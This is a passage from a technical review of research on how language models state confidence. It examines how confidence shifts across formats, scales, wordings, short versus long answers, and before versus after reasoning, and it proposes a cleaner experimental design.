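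This could explain a correlation of 0.4, but it is unlikely to explain one of −0.07. The correlation would have been clearly positive if the models had reliably passed on the few answers with low numbers, even if all the differences between 90 and 100 were noise.

Differences between models could also have lowered the correlations, since Ghosh and colleagues report only one per pair of formats for all the models together. If one model always stated 100 and often passed on the bet, while another always stated 90 and never passed, pooling their answers would produce a negative correlation between number and bet, even though neither model was inconsistent about which of its answers were safer. The base model did use the formats differently from the others, since almost all its labels were either "certain" or "no idea".

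The study also doesn't report how well stated confidence correlates between two slightly different wordings of the same format, so it gives no baseline for ordinary noise. If that correlation were 0.3, the correlation of 0.126 between number and label would look much less dramatic.

All five models are small and belong to one family, so the correlations may not carry over to current frontier models. The result still shows that the formats aren't interchangeable in general, so anyone treating them as equivalent for a larger model has to test that assumption.

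### Comparison with probes and sampling agreement

The same study compared stated confidence with sampling agreement across ten answers per question, and with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Ghosh and colleagues used the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, to train the probe to predict whether the ten answers would vary more in meaning than usual. For stated confidence they used the labels, converted to fixed probabilities, so the crowding of the 0 to 100 numbers doesn't affect this comparison.

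They split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

*Reliability* is calibration error, so lower is better. *Resolution* measures how far the signal separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are unlikely to be. *Uncertainty* depends only on the questions and equals the Brier score a forecaster would get by always stating the average accuracy. With 28% of answers right, it is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. A perfect signal would have a resolution equal to the uncertainty and a Brier score of zero.

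The labels had a resolution of 0.032, or 16% of the maximum, compared with 0.052 (25%) for the probe and 0.064 (31%) for sampling agreement. The probe's Brier score, 0.152, was also between those of the other two. None of the signals was good, but the labels gave the least information about which answers were right.

The raw correlation between stated confidence and the probe's scores was only 0.086. It rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated both signals separately for each model and question set. Recalibration moves every score towards the average accuracy for its set, so both signals become high on easy sets and low on hard ones. Pooling the sets then produces a high correlation, even if the two signals don't match on particular questions.

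A cut-off can mislead in a similar way. Ghosh and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as high confidence and found 90 answers with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, but only 9 with the opposite pattern. After recalibration, stated confidence almost never rose above 0.5, so few answers could fall into the second group. The counts make the models look far too underconfident, but the average difference between the two signals, measured without the cut-off, was close to zero.

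The probe is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows. Ghosh and colleagues looked for the earliest layer of each network at which a probe worked. For factual questions, the probe at that layer usually did no better than a classifier that was given only the words of the question. The probe may have learned which kinds of question tend to produce scattered answers.

### Rewording the request

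Other studies have found stated confidence to be much steadier. Xia and colleagues tested eleven models on four sets of factual questions, including GPT-4o and an open model with 123 billion parameters. Their *robustness* score takes the standard deviation of a model's confidence across several prompts for each question, considering only prompts that led to equivalent answers. It then averages these deviations over the *N* questions and subtracts the result from 1:

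$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_i$$

Xia and colleagues scored how stable a model's stated confidence is when the prompt is reworded, with 1 meaning that it never changes. Stated confidence scored 0.986 when they reworded the request for the answer, but this was an easy test because the later request for confidence stayed the same. The score fell to 0.913 when they changed the request for confidence itself.

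The second test varied the form of the answer as well as the wording of the question. Five of its seven prompts asked for a number, on different scales and with different words for confidence. The other two asked for one of thirteen phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", presented either as a plain list or as lettered options.

A robustness score of 0.913 corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.087. A standard deviation can't be more than half the distance between the highest and lowest values, so the highest and lowest values were on average at least 17 percentage points apart. Part of this gap comes from converting phrases into numbers. "Almost certain" counts as 0.95 and no phrase on the list counts as 1, so a model that replies "100%" to one prompt and "almost certain" to another gets a lower score even though it hasn't contradicted itself.

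Averages can also hide large swings in stated confidence. In one example, the 123-billion-parameter model correctly named titanium under ten wordings of the request for an answer. It stated 100% confidence in that answer after five of the wordings and 0% after the other five.

Xia and colleagues also measured correlations between the seven prompts in some of the models. Numbers on different scales agreed fairly well with each other but less well with the phrases. Larger models were more consistent, while models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered phrases. This fits the low correlation between number and label in the small Qwen models.

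In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested a change much closer to pure rewording, on larger models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 100 factual questions under two instructions. One told them to rate their confidence between 0 and 1, and the other told them to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude. With web search on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.86.

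These are Pearson correlations, which depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, so a few extreme values can dominate them. If 90 answers score around 0.95 under both instructions and the other ten score 0.2 under both, the correlation will be high even if the order of the 90 under one instruction is unrelated to their order under the other. The result therefore shows that the models give low scores to largely the same answers when the wording changes, but it doesn't establish that they rank the remaining answers in a similar order.

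*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on difficult multiple-choice questions. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal had little effect on average confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy changed by less than 0.10 in four of the five models, and all five remained heavily overconfident.

In that study, one wording of the questions let a program extract a confidence score from fewer than 5% of Mistral 7B's replies on three of the five question sets, though it could usually extract one with other wordings. A comparison that includes only replies with an extractable score may therefore cover quite different answers under each wording.

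### Robustness and rank correlation

The high robustness scores are consistent with the low rank correlations because robustness depends on how far each confidence score moves, while rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. In the first example below, the scores of four answers hardly move, but their order reverses. In the second, the scores fall by 40 points and their order stays the same.

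| Example | First format | Second format | Robustness | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small moves, reversed order | 95, 96, 97, 98 | 98, 97, 96, 95 | 0.99 | −1 |
| Large moves, same order | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0.80 | 1 |

The first robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of each answer's two scores, after dividing the scores by 100. The first answer's scores are 0.95 and 0.98, which have a standard deviation of 0.015. The standard deviations for the other three answers are 0.005, 0.005 and 0.015. The average is 0.01, so robustness is 0.99.

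Which measure matters depends on the use. Suppose a company sends every answer below 80% to a human reviewer. In the first example, it would send nothing under either format, so the reversal makes no difference. But if the reviewer instead checks only the two least certain answers, they would check the first two under one format and the last two under the other. In the second example, the company would send two answers under the first format and all four under the second, but a reviewer who checks only the two least certain answers would check the same two under both.

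A ceiling effect makes the first pattern likely, because a shift of a point or two is then enough to change an answer's rank.

The arithmetic explains only part of the difference between the studies. Kale also measured correlations and found them high, but compared two wordings of one numerical request and used far stronger models. The low correlations came from comparing numbers, labels and bets in small models. None of these studies tried all three formats on a frontier model, so we can't yet say how much of the instability is due to format and how much to model size.

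### Confidence that ignores the answer

A confidence score that never changes is perfectly robust, so Xia and colleagues added two measures that vary the answer and keep the prompt fixed. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. *Stability* is high if answers with the same meaning receive similar confidence. *Sensitivity* is high if confidence differs more between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest group.

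Stated confidence scored 0.98 to 1.00 for stability, depending on the question set, but only 0.03 to 0.08 for sensitivity. These scores are close to the stability of 1 and sensitivity of 0 that a model would get if it gave the same confidence for every possible answer to a question. When a model gave two incompatible answers to a question, its confidence in them typically differed by a few percentage points. P(True), which is calculated from the probabilities of the words "True" and "False", scored between 0.18 and 0.28 for sensitivity.

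Sensitivity measures whether confidence changes, without checking that it changes in the right direction. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It stated 100% confidence in "convex", which is wrong, and 0% in both "concave" and "concave lens". The model still gets the highest possible sensitivity score.

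Xia and colleagues also tested whether the changes were related to correctness. They separated pairs of answers that were both right or both wrong from pairs in which only one was right. A useful signal should be more sensitive to the second kind. The sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.23 for the first kind to 0.35 for the second, while that of stated confidence hardly rose, from 0.084 to 0.089.

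For these models, a steady confidence number is poor evidence of a stable assessment of a particular answer. It may reflect how hard the question looks, or a tendency to state 95%. To check whether the model is assessing the answer itself, a researcher has to give it a wrong answer as well and see whether its confidence drops.

### Stories that settle how certain to be

It is hard to say how confident a model should be in a particular answer to a trivia question. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) avoids this problem by using short stories in which logic determines how confident a reader should be. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box, but a reader can't know.

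They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 150 stories of the certain kind and 300 of the uncertain kind, with its extended reasoning switched off. In one format, the model completed a sentence about the object, so it had to choose between words such as "is" and "might be". In another, it answered the question but could say "I don't know". In the last, it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.

The model expressed certainty in the certain stories under every format. In the uncertain stories, the formats gave very different results:

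| Format | What counted as certain | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | An assertion, such as "is" | 14% |
| Option to say "I don't know" | Any other answer | 27% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Only a 5 | 80% |

The criteria differ, but this doesn't explain the high figure for scores. A 4 out of 5 counted as uncertain, which favoured the model, but it still chose 5 in most of the uncertain stories. The 14% leaves out 61 replies that listed all the possible places or repeated the story. Counting those as uncertain lowers the figure to about 11% and slightly widens the gap between words and numbers.

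Some of the 5s may be reasonable replies to a different question, though. Mazzaccara and colleagues asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", and the model gave its score without first stating an answer. The best answer to an uncertain story is that nobody can tell from the information given, and a careful reader could be completely confident of that. The format may therefore have changed comprehension, one of the four stages of answering, in which case part of the gap isn't a form artifact. Asking for the probability that the pencil is in the blue box would have removed the ambiguity.

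The story's language also mattered. When the model was asked to complete sentences, it was right in 86% of the uncertain stories in English, 64% in Chinese and 44% in Italian.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network. They used a transcoder, a tool that represents part of a network's computation as many separate *features*, most of them inactive at any given moment. They selected 20 features that were more active in the uncertain stories and that made the model more likely to write "might" and "could". Then they changed the activity of those features while the model was writing.

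Strengthening the features corrected 32 of the 34 wrong sentences. It also turned 30 of the 82 wrong answers in the second format into "I don't know", but it corrected only one of the 241 wrong scores.

Switching the features off had the opposite effect. In stories where the model had hedged correctly, its success rate fell from 99% to zero. Switching off the top 20 features for certainty had no effect on the certain stories, and switching off random features made no difference either. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model asserts by default and that a small group of features overrides this when a story calls for doubt, so the model writes "is" if those features are too weak.

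The intervention suggests that hedging in a sentence and saying "I don't know" have a partly shared cause inside this model. It is less clear whether the scores share that cause. Strengthening the features steadily lowered the expected score, but the model gave 5 an average probability of 0.95 in the wrong cases, so the shift almost never made another number the most likely. The features may affect the score too weakly to overcome a strong tendency to say 5. Mazzaccara and colleagues also chose the features for their effect on "might" and "could", which put the scores at a disadvantage. Features chosen for their effect on the score might work better.

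### Changing the scale

If models favour the top of a scale, a different scale might help. Dai and Wang found that three values made up 78% to 92% of confidence reports on a scale from 0 to 100. They also tried scales with other lengths and endpoints. Every prompt explained that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty. The questions covered general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions.

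They scored each scale by *metacognitive efficiency*, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its own right and wrong answers, adjusted for the difficulty of the task. A score of 1 means that confidence captures all the available information about correctness, and 0 means that it captures none. These are the averages for seven models:

| Scale | Metacognitive efficiency |
|---|---|
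| 0 to 5 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.76 |

The 0 to 20 scale was best for every model, though the gains over the 0 to 100 scale were modest, from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the models weren't simply answering better on the shorter scale.

A model that uses only multiples of five on a scale from 0 to 100 has 21 values to choose from, as many as on a scale from 0 to 20. But on general-knowledge questions, 94% of GPT-5.2's reports on the longer scale were multiples of five, mostly near the top. On the shorter scale, 61% were, and the reports were spread much more evenly over the available values.

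The shorter scale may not give a better ranking of answers. Dai and Wang calculated efficiency by splitting the reports into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale. So few values are in use that moving a common one across the split can change the efficiency, even if the order of the answers stays the same. An AUROC for each scale would show whether the order had improved, but they give it only for 0 to 100. The shorter scale did improve calibration, lowering GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.08 to 0.05.

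Dai and Wang also kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 and 60. A model using the new scale correctly would adjust its reports to fit. On a scale from 60 to 100, for example, 80% confidence should become 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 92, and complete uncertainty should become 60. Raising the bottom to 20 had little effect, but with 60 at the bottom the reports stayed clustered near 100. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the original scale and only about 3 points on the new one. Efficiency fell in all six models tested, by 0.16 to 0.23.

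This differs from what Schwarz and colleagues found in people, who seemed to take the numbers on a scale as a clue to its meaning. The models seem to have taken too little account of the numbers. If a model gives 90 by default on both scales, that answer means 90% confidence on the original scale but only 75% on the scale from 60 to 100.

Unusual endpoints caused similar problems. On a scale from 0 to 73, most reports were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of reports fell well outside the permitted range. Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced efficiency by 0.02 in every model.

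Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to the frequency of round numbers in training text. As support, they show that two of the models reported multiples of five more often under the conditions in which they gave those numbers more token probability. This correlation is almost inevitable, because the software picked the most probable token each time. It confirms that the models' output probabilities favor multiples of five, but does little to show why. Post-training could also have taught models to state 95%.

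In a further test, Dai and Wang reversed the scale for GPT-5.2, so that 0 meant certainty and 100 meant no confidence. The model's efficiency on general-knowledge questions fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. If it had ignored the instruction and kept giving high numbers to its safest answers, those answers would have counted as its least confident. GPT-5.2 could evidently follow a change in which end of the scale meant certainty, even though it adjusted poorly when the bottom of the scale moved to 60.

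## Short questions and long answers about the same fact

A paragraph about *Fight Club* might give the film's director, release date and running time. A model could be sure of the director but guessing at the running time. To check its confidence, someone can ask for the running time alone, or ask for the whole paragraph and see whether the model hedges on the running time. Comparing the two methods requires pairs of questions that cover the same facts.

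*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such pairs from Wikidata, a public database. The dataset has about 4,000 requests for a paragraph and more than 20,000 short questions about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. For the film *V for Vendetta*, one request asks for a paragraph that includes the running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Six short questions ask for the same facts one at a time. Naming the facts stops the model from filling the paragraph with the facts it is most likely to get right. Both kinds of prompt also included an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model was unsure of.

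### Known and unknown facts

Yang and colleagues decided whether a model knew a fact by asking it the short question about that fact five times, with some randomness in the sampling. They counted the fact as known if at least one answer was right, and as unknown otherwise.

This is a lenient standard. A model with only a 20% chance of answering correctly each time has a probability of

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

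of getting at least one answer right. About two-thirds of such facts therefore count as known, even though a hedge would suit them well. The unknown facts make a better test, because a model that is wrong five times out of five usually has good reason to hedge. There are exceptions where the database is incomplete. It gives "video on demand" as the only distribution format for *V for Vendetta*, so a model that answered "DVD" could lose the point.

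Each model then answered the short and long questions, and GPT-4o classified its treatment of every fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The table gives the share of unknown facts that each model marked as uncertain:

| Model | Short answers | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.4% | 1.1% |
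| Llama 3 70B | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.8% | 2.8% |

Eight of the ten models hedged more often in short answers, but the differences are small because no model hedged on more than 6% of the facts it didn't know. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

It is also unclear which models hedged most accurately. The text of *UNCLE* favours the open models in one place and the closed ones in another. In its results table, 37% to 58% of the open models' hedges in paragraphs fell on unknown facts, compared with 8% to 32% for the closed models. This comparison is misleading because the open models mostly knew less, so more of their hedges would have fallen on unknown facts even at random. The published scores imply that Llama 3 8B didn't know roughly 38% of the facts, and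 41% of its hedges fell on unknown facts. For GPT-4, the figures were roughly 15% and 14%. By this measure, neither model's hedges were much better than random.

### Why high agreement can mean little

Llama 3 8B stated 91.8% of the facts with certainty in both forms, and Mistral 7B stated 84.5%. This could look like stable confidence, but any model that rarely hedges will treat most facts alike in both forms. The figures that Yang and colleagues give for Mistral make it possible to compare the overlap with chance:

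| | Certain in the paragraph | Uncertain in the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain in the short answer** | 84.5% | 1.0% |
| **Uncertain in the short answer** | 14.3% | 0.2% |

Mistral hedged on 14.5% of the facts in short answers and 1.2% in paragraphs. If the two sets of hedges were unrelated, Mistral would hedge on about 0.2% of the facts in both formats (0.145 × 0.012), which matches the observed figure. Mistral was therefore no more likely to hedge on a fact in a paragraph when it had hedged on that fact in a short answer.

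The exact shares are doubtful. The accompanying text gives one label the opposite meaning from the caption, and the table above follows the caption. Mistral's hedging rate in short answers is also more than twice what the main results imply. With either set of numbers, though, agreement is high because the model rarely hedged.

### Training on one form

Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to hedge, using short questions, paragraphs or a mixture of both. For the short questions, the preferred reply was to admit ignorance unless the model had answered correctly all ten times. For the paragraphs, the preferred version kept the true claims and hedged the false ones.

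| Model | Training | Unknown facts hedged: short answers | Unknown facts hedged: paragraphs | Known facts stated correctly: short answers | Known facts stated correctly: paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 2% | 1% | 89% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | Short | 39% | 13% | 80% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | Paragraphs | 71% | 41% | 61% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 3% | 2% | 90% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | Short | 46% | 11% | 77% | 80% |
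| Mistral 7B | Paragraphs | 58% | 38% | 63% | 62% |

Training on short questions carried over poorly to paragraphs. Training on paragraphs affected both short answers and paragraphs, and led to more hedging in short answers than training on short questions did. Some of this extra hedging was indiscriminate. After training on paragraphs, both models gave fewer correct answers to questions about known facts, and 55% of Llama's hedges in short answers were on unknown facts, compared with 63% after training on short questions.

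After the mixed training, Mistral hedged on 43% of unknown facts in paragraphs but only 28% in short answers, reversing the usual order. This reversal is hard to explain if the model hedged whenever a single degree of confidence fell below a single threshold. It seems more likely that the model learned to hedge in partly separate ways for the two forms.

Examples in the prompt also worked unevenly. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 ten examples of suitable hedging, without extra training, it hedged on 86% of unknown facts in short answers but only 12.5% in paragraphs. The examples also made it far too cautious on short questions, where it stated only 23% of the known facts correctly.

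These are large effects of form on hedging. They may not be artifacts of form, because a model can give different answers to paired questions about the same fact. For example, it might give one running time in reply to the short question and a different one in the paragraph.

### When the answer changes too

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) measures how often models give different answers about the same fact in short and long form. Its test, called SLAQ, covers five facts about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure. For each topic, 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters answered five separate questions and, independently, one long query that asked for all five facts.

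The short and long answers were either both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts, depending on the model. For the other 22% to 27%, the model gave two different answers, and the short one was usually the correct one.

The true rate of change is probably higher, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. In one example, the correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE. A model that answers "264 to 243 BCE" to the short question and "264 to 241 AD" in the long reply is wrong both times, so its answers are counted as agreeing. Such cases could be common, since every model was wrong in both forms more often than it was right in both. For the most extreme model, agreement of about 75% would consist of 12% of facts it got right in both forms and 63% it got wrong in both.

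Accuracy in the long replies fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. The length of the reply may cause this drop, but the later facts may also be harder, because an AI model wrote the questions from each article and could have started with the best-known facts. Measuring the accuracy of the short answers in the same order would help separate the two explanations.

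Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four right answers in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, while after three wrong ones it was right 24% of the time. According to ul Islam and colleagues, this is momentum, in which success or failure on one fact affects the next. But differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects any other. Four right answers in a row almost certainly mean the topic is popular, so the next answer is right about 60% of the time. Three wrong answers suggest an obscure topic, so the next is right about 24% of the time.

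ul Islam and colleagues also looked inside four small models by switching off components one at a time to see which ones mattered for each answer. The components used for the short and long replies overlapped slightly more when both replies were right than when only one was (0.32 against 0.27, where 1 means identical sets). This fits the idea that a model sometimes reaches a fact by different routes in the two forms. But a right answer and a wrong one also contain different words, which could reduce the overlap by itself.

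A model often gives a different answer in a long response than it gives to a short question, which is the important result for a study of confidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a film's running time when asked directly, but gives a different time, with a hedge, in a paragraph about the film. The two levels of confidence are about different claims, and they conflict only if the probabilities add up to more than 100%, since a film can't have two running times. A researcher who compares only the confidence would record a drop and might wrongly blame the form of the question.

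### Turning hedges into numbers

Even when the claim stays the same, the researcher has to compare a number from the short question with words from the paragraph. A fixed table for converting words to numbers is unreliable because the meaning of a hedge depends on the subject. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. People also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame. A model trained on human writing may have picked up similar habits, and might hedge more about a disease than about a film when it is equally sure of both.

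Hedges could still be useful if each model used them consistently, because researchers could then work out what each phrase means for that model. Liu, Zong and colleagues tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025). They gave each phrase a value equal to the accuracy of the answers that contained it. For example, if GPT-4o were right in 80 of the 100 answers where it wrote "fairly certain", the phrase would have a value of 80% for that model and question set.

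These values transferred well to new questions from the same set, with an average calibration error of 8 percentage points. On a different set the error rose to 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points when the models stated a number. The order of the phrases also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. A phrase's value largely followed the model's overall accuracy on the set, so "fairly certain" indicated lower accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones.

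Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared a model's hedges with its consistency instead of its accuracy. For each sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and measured how many did not contradict that sentence. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions, and treated the absence of a hedge as another marker.

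The order of the markers looked much more stable in this study, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, but most of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it held steady for one small model. For most models, then, the presence of a hedge carries some stable information, much more than the choice of hedge does.

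Newer models haven't clearly solved this problem. When Liu and Cohan applied the values from one question set to another, the average error was 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.26 for GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini's error was lower, but its markers all had similar values, which leaves little room for error. If their average value were 0.9, for example, the typical spread between them would be only about 0.07.

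Both studies used fairly brief answers and name longer texts as a limitation. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) judges texts by how well calibrated people's forecasts are after reading them, which avoids assigning a value to each phrase. The study trained a model to write texts that lead to well-calibrated forecasts, and the improvement carried over to scientific questions. It also simulated readers and checked the simulation against real ones. This method takes the whole text into account, including the wording around a hedge, but it measures what readers learn from the text, which may differ from how sure the model is.

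### Claims without a hedge

Most claims in a model's paragraph carry no hedge, but the evidence from short answers is against counting them all as certain. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models factual questions without mentioning uncertainty. They found no hedge in 75% of the wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. Using the strength of the wording to separate right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance.

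The set-up contributed to these results. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the coding rules put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement. The two coders often disagreed at first, and agreed fully only after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

Sadi and colleagues also removed essential information from the questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they had to guess who the question was about, but only 6% of those answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The models hedged in 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions, close to the 22% for complete ones, so an unhedged answer can be a guess.

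A model has more ways to leave uncertainty unstated in a paragraph than in a short answer. For example, it can follow the conventions of a genre such as the encyclopedia entry, which rarely states how sure the writer is of a date. Ulmer and colleagues found that the hedging of five commercial models depended heavily on the domain and the conversation.

A model writing a long answer can also leave out a fact it is unsure of. The scoring instructions in *UNCLE* count an omitted fact as incorrect, so a model that leaves out an unknown running time gets the same mark as one that invents a figure. Some of the unknown facts that seem to lack a hedge may therefore not appear in the paragraphs at all. It is much harder to leave out the running time in reply to a short question about it, because the model has to answer, hedge or decline.

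Readers also can't always tell how much of a sentence a hedge covers. In "The film probably came out in 1999 and runs for 139 minutes", the doubt might apply only to the year or to both facts. A single score for the whole text has a similar problem. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that one verdict on a long answer can't show which of its claims are doubtful.

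Asking for a score after every claim removes much of this ambiguity. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence score for each claim. The average confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for those it contradicted. The gap is encouraging, but Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and the model could choose facts it was likely to get right. The result therefore can't show whether the model would have stated equal confidence in the same facts in short answers.

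### Designing a clean comparison

A clean comparison of short and long answers would keep the claim the same, vary only the form, and score every reply by the same rule. Each study above does part of this. *UNCLE* covers the same facts in both forms but lets the answers change, and SLAQ records changes in correctness but doesn't measure confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers the same when they reworded their requests for confidence, but only for short answers.

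**Fixing the claim** means giving the model a complete statement, such as "*Fight Club* runs for 139 minutes", and asking about that same statement in every form. Half the statements should be false, such as "*Fight Club* runs for 151 minutes", to check that the model's confidence depends on the statement. Every prompt should attribute the statement to the same source, since models show more confidence in an answer that appears in their own turn.

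In the long prompt, researchers could then ask for a paragraph about the film that covers its running time and whether the statement is right. The paragraph would be a little unnatural, because few introductions to a film discuss whether its running time is correct. Researchers could add a version in which the model answers freely, and compare confidence only where the short and long answers match. Matching answers will tend to involve the facts the model is most reliable on, so this version can't replace the one with fixed claims.

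**Varying only the form** is harder than it sounds, because a bare number and an ordinary paragraph differ in two ways. One is longer, and it uses words where the other uses a number. Four conditions separate the two differences:

| | Confidence as a number | Confidence in words |
|---|---|---|
| **One claim** | "85%" | "It probably runs for 139 minutes." |
| **Paragraph** | A score after each sentence | Hedges wherever the model puts them |

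Comparing the rows shows the effect of length, and comparing the columns shows the effect of using numbers instead of words. The paragraph with scores can use the prompt from *LoVeC* (2025), which instructs the model to end each sentence with a number from 0 to 10. The same scale can be used for a single claim. Each sentence should contain only one claim, because otherwise it is unclear which claim the score applies to, as can happen with a hedge.

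The position of the claim within the paragraph should also vary. A claim at the end follows several sentences that the model has just written, and these may change its assessment, as written reasoning can. If confidence changes only for claims near the end, the preceding text is a more likely cause than the request for a paragraph.

Scoring by one rule means that the same readers, or the same automated judge, estimate from every reply how likely the model considers the statement to be. They should judge only the text and ignore what they know about the film. If the paragraph omits the statement or replaces it with a different one, they should record that separately and not count it as certainty. People should check a sample of the automated decisions. When Meyer and colleagues checked the 20 biographical claims that their automated judge had marked as contradicted, they had to correct 15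 labels.

*IUQ* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of claims in a long text by turning each claim back into a short question and measuring the model's uncertainty about the answer. This may work well for finding doubtful claims, but it is unsuitable here because it would replace the confidence expressed in the long text with a measurement from short answers.

The researcher should repeat each condition several times to measure random variation. If the gap in stated confidence between short answers and paragraphs is clearly larger than that variation when the claims are fixed, the form of the answer probably causes it. If the gap appears only when the model answers freely, it is more likely because the model gave different answers.

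## Asking before or after the model reasons

Many current models are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. A researcher can therefore ask for confidence before the working starts or after the answer is finished. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, treat these as two different quantities. If *x* is the question, *z* the reasoning and *y* the answer, they are

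$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{right} \mid x) \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{right} \mid x, z, y)$$

Confidence stated before reasoning estimates the chance that the model will get the question right, while confidence stated afterwards estimates the chance that the particular answer it gave is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in six runs out of ten. The correct confidence before reasoning is 60% in every run. After reasoning, a perfect judge would assign 100% to the six correct answers and 0% to the four wrong ones, which is consistent with the earlier 60%.

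Reasoning can give the model new information. A model can't do a long calculation in one step, so it doesn't have the result until it works through the steps. In an example from Finlay and colleagues, a model was 80% sure that it would solve a physics problem. Its calculation then gave zero, which wasn't among the four options. It guessed that the question contained a typo, picked an option and lowered its confidence to 30%. The answer was wrong, and lowering its confidence was a sensible response to the mismatch.

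### The averaging test

The two quantities can differ on any single run, but probability theory links their averages:

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \sum_{z,\,y} P(z, y \mid x)\; P(\text{right} \mid x, z, y)$$

The left side is the model's confidence before reasoning. The right side is the average of its confidence after reasoning across all possible runs, weighted by how often each run occurs. Over many runs of the same question, the average confidence after reasoning should therefore equal the confidence before it.

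Suppose a model states 60% confidence before it reasons. If half its runs then end at 90% and half at 30%, the average is 60% and the reports are coherent. If every run ends at 90%, the reports are incoherent, because the model should have stated 90% at the start.

A model can pass the test with inaccurate numbers. For example, a model that is right 10% of the time could state 60% before reasoning and average 60% afterwards. When a model fails, at least one of its numbers is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

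It is hard to get a reasoning model's confidence before it attempts a question, because it may work out the whole answer in hidden reasoning before it replies. For this reason, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, switched reasoning off when they asked models to predict their success on short programming tasks.

Asking for confidence first may also harm the model's attempt at the problem. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained a small Llama model to state its confidence on school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 69% to 71% when the confidence question came after the answer, but fell below the untrained model's accuracy when the question came before the reasoning. They trained a separate version for each position, so the training, rather than the early question itself, may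 have caused the drop. Asking for the forecast in a separate conversation is still safer.

### A model trained to state both

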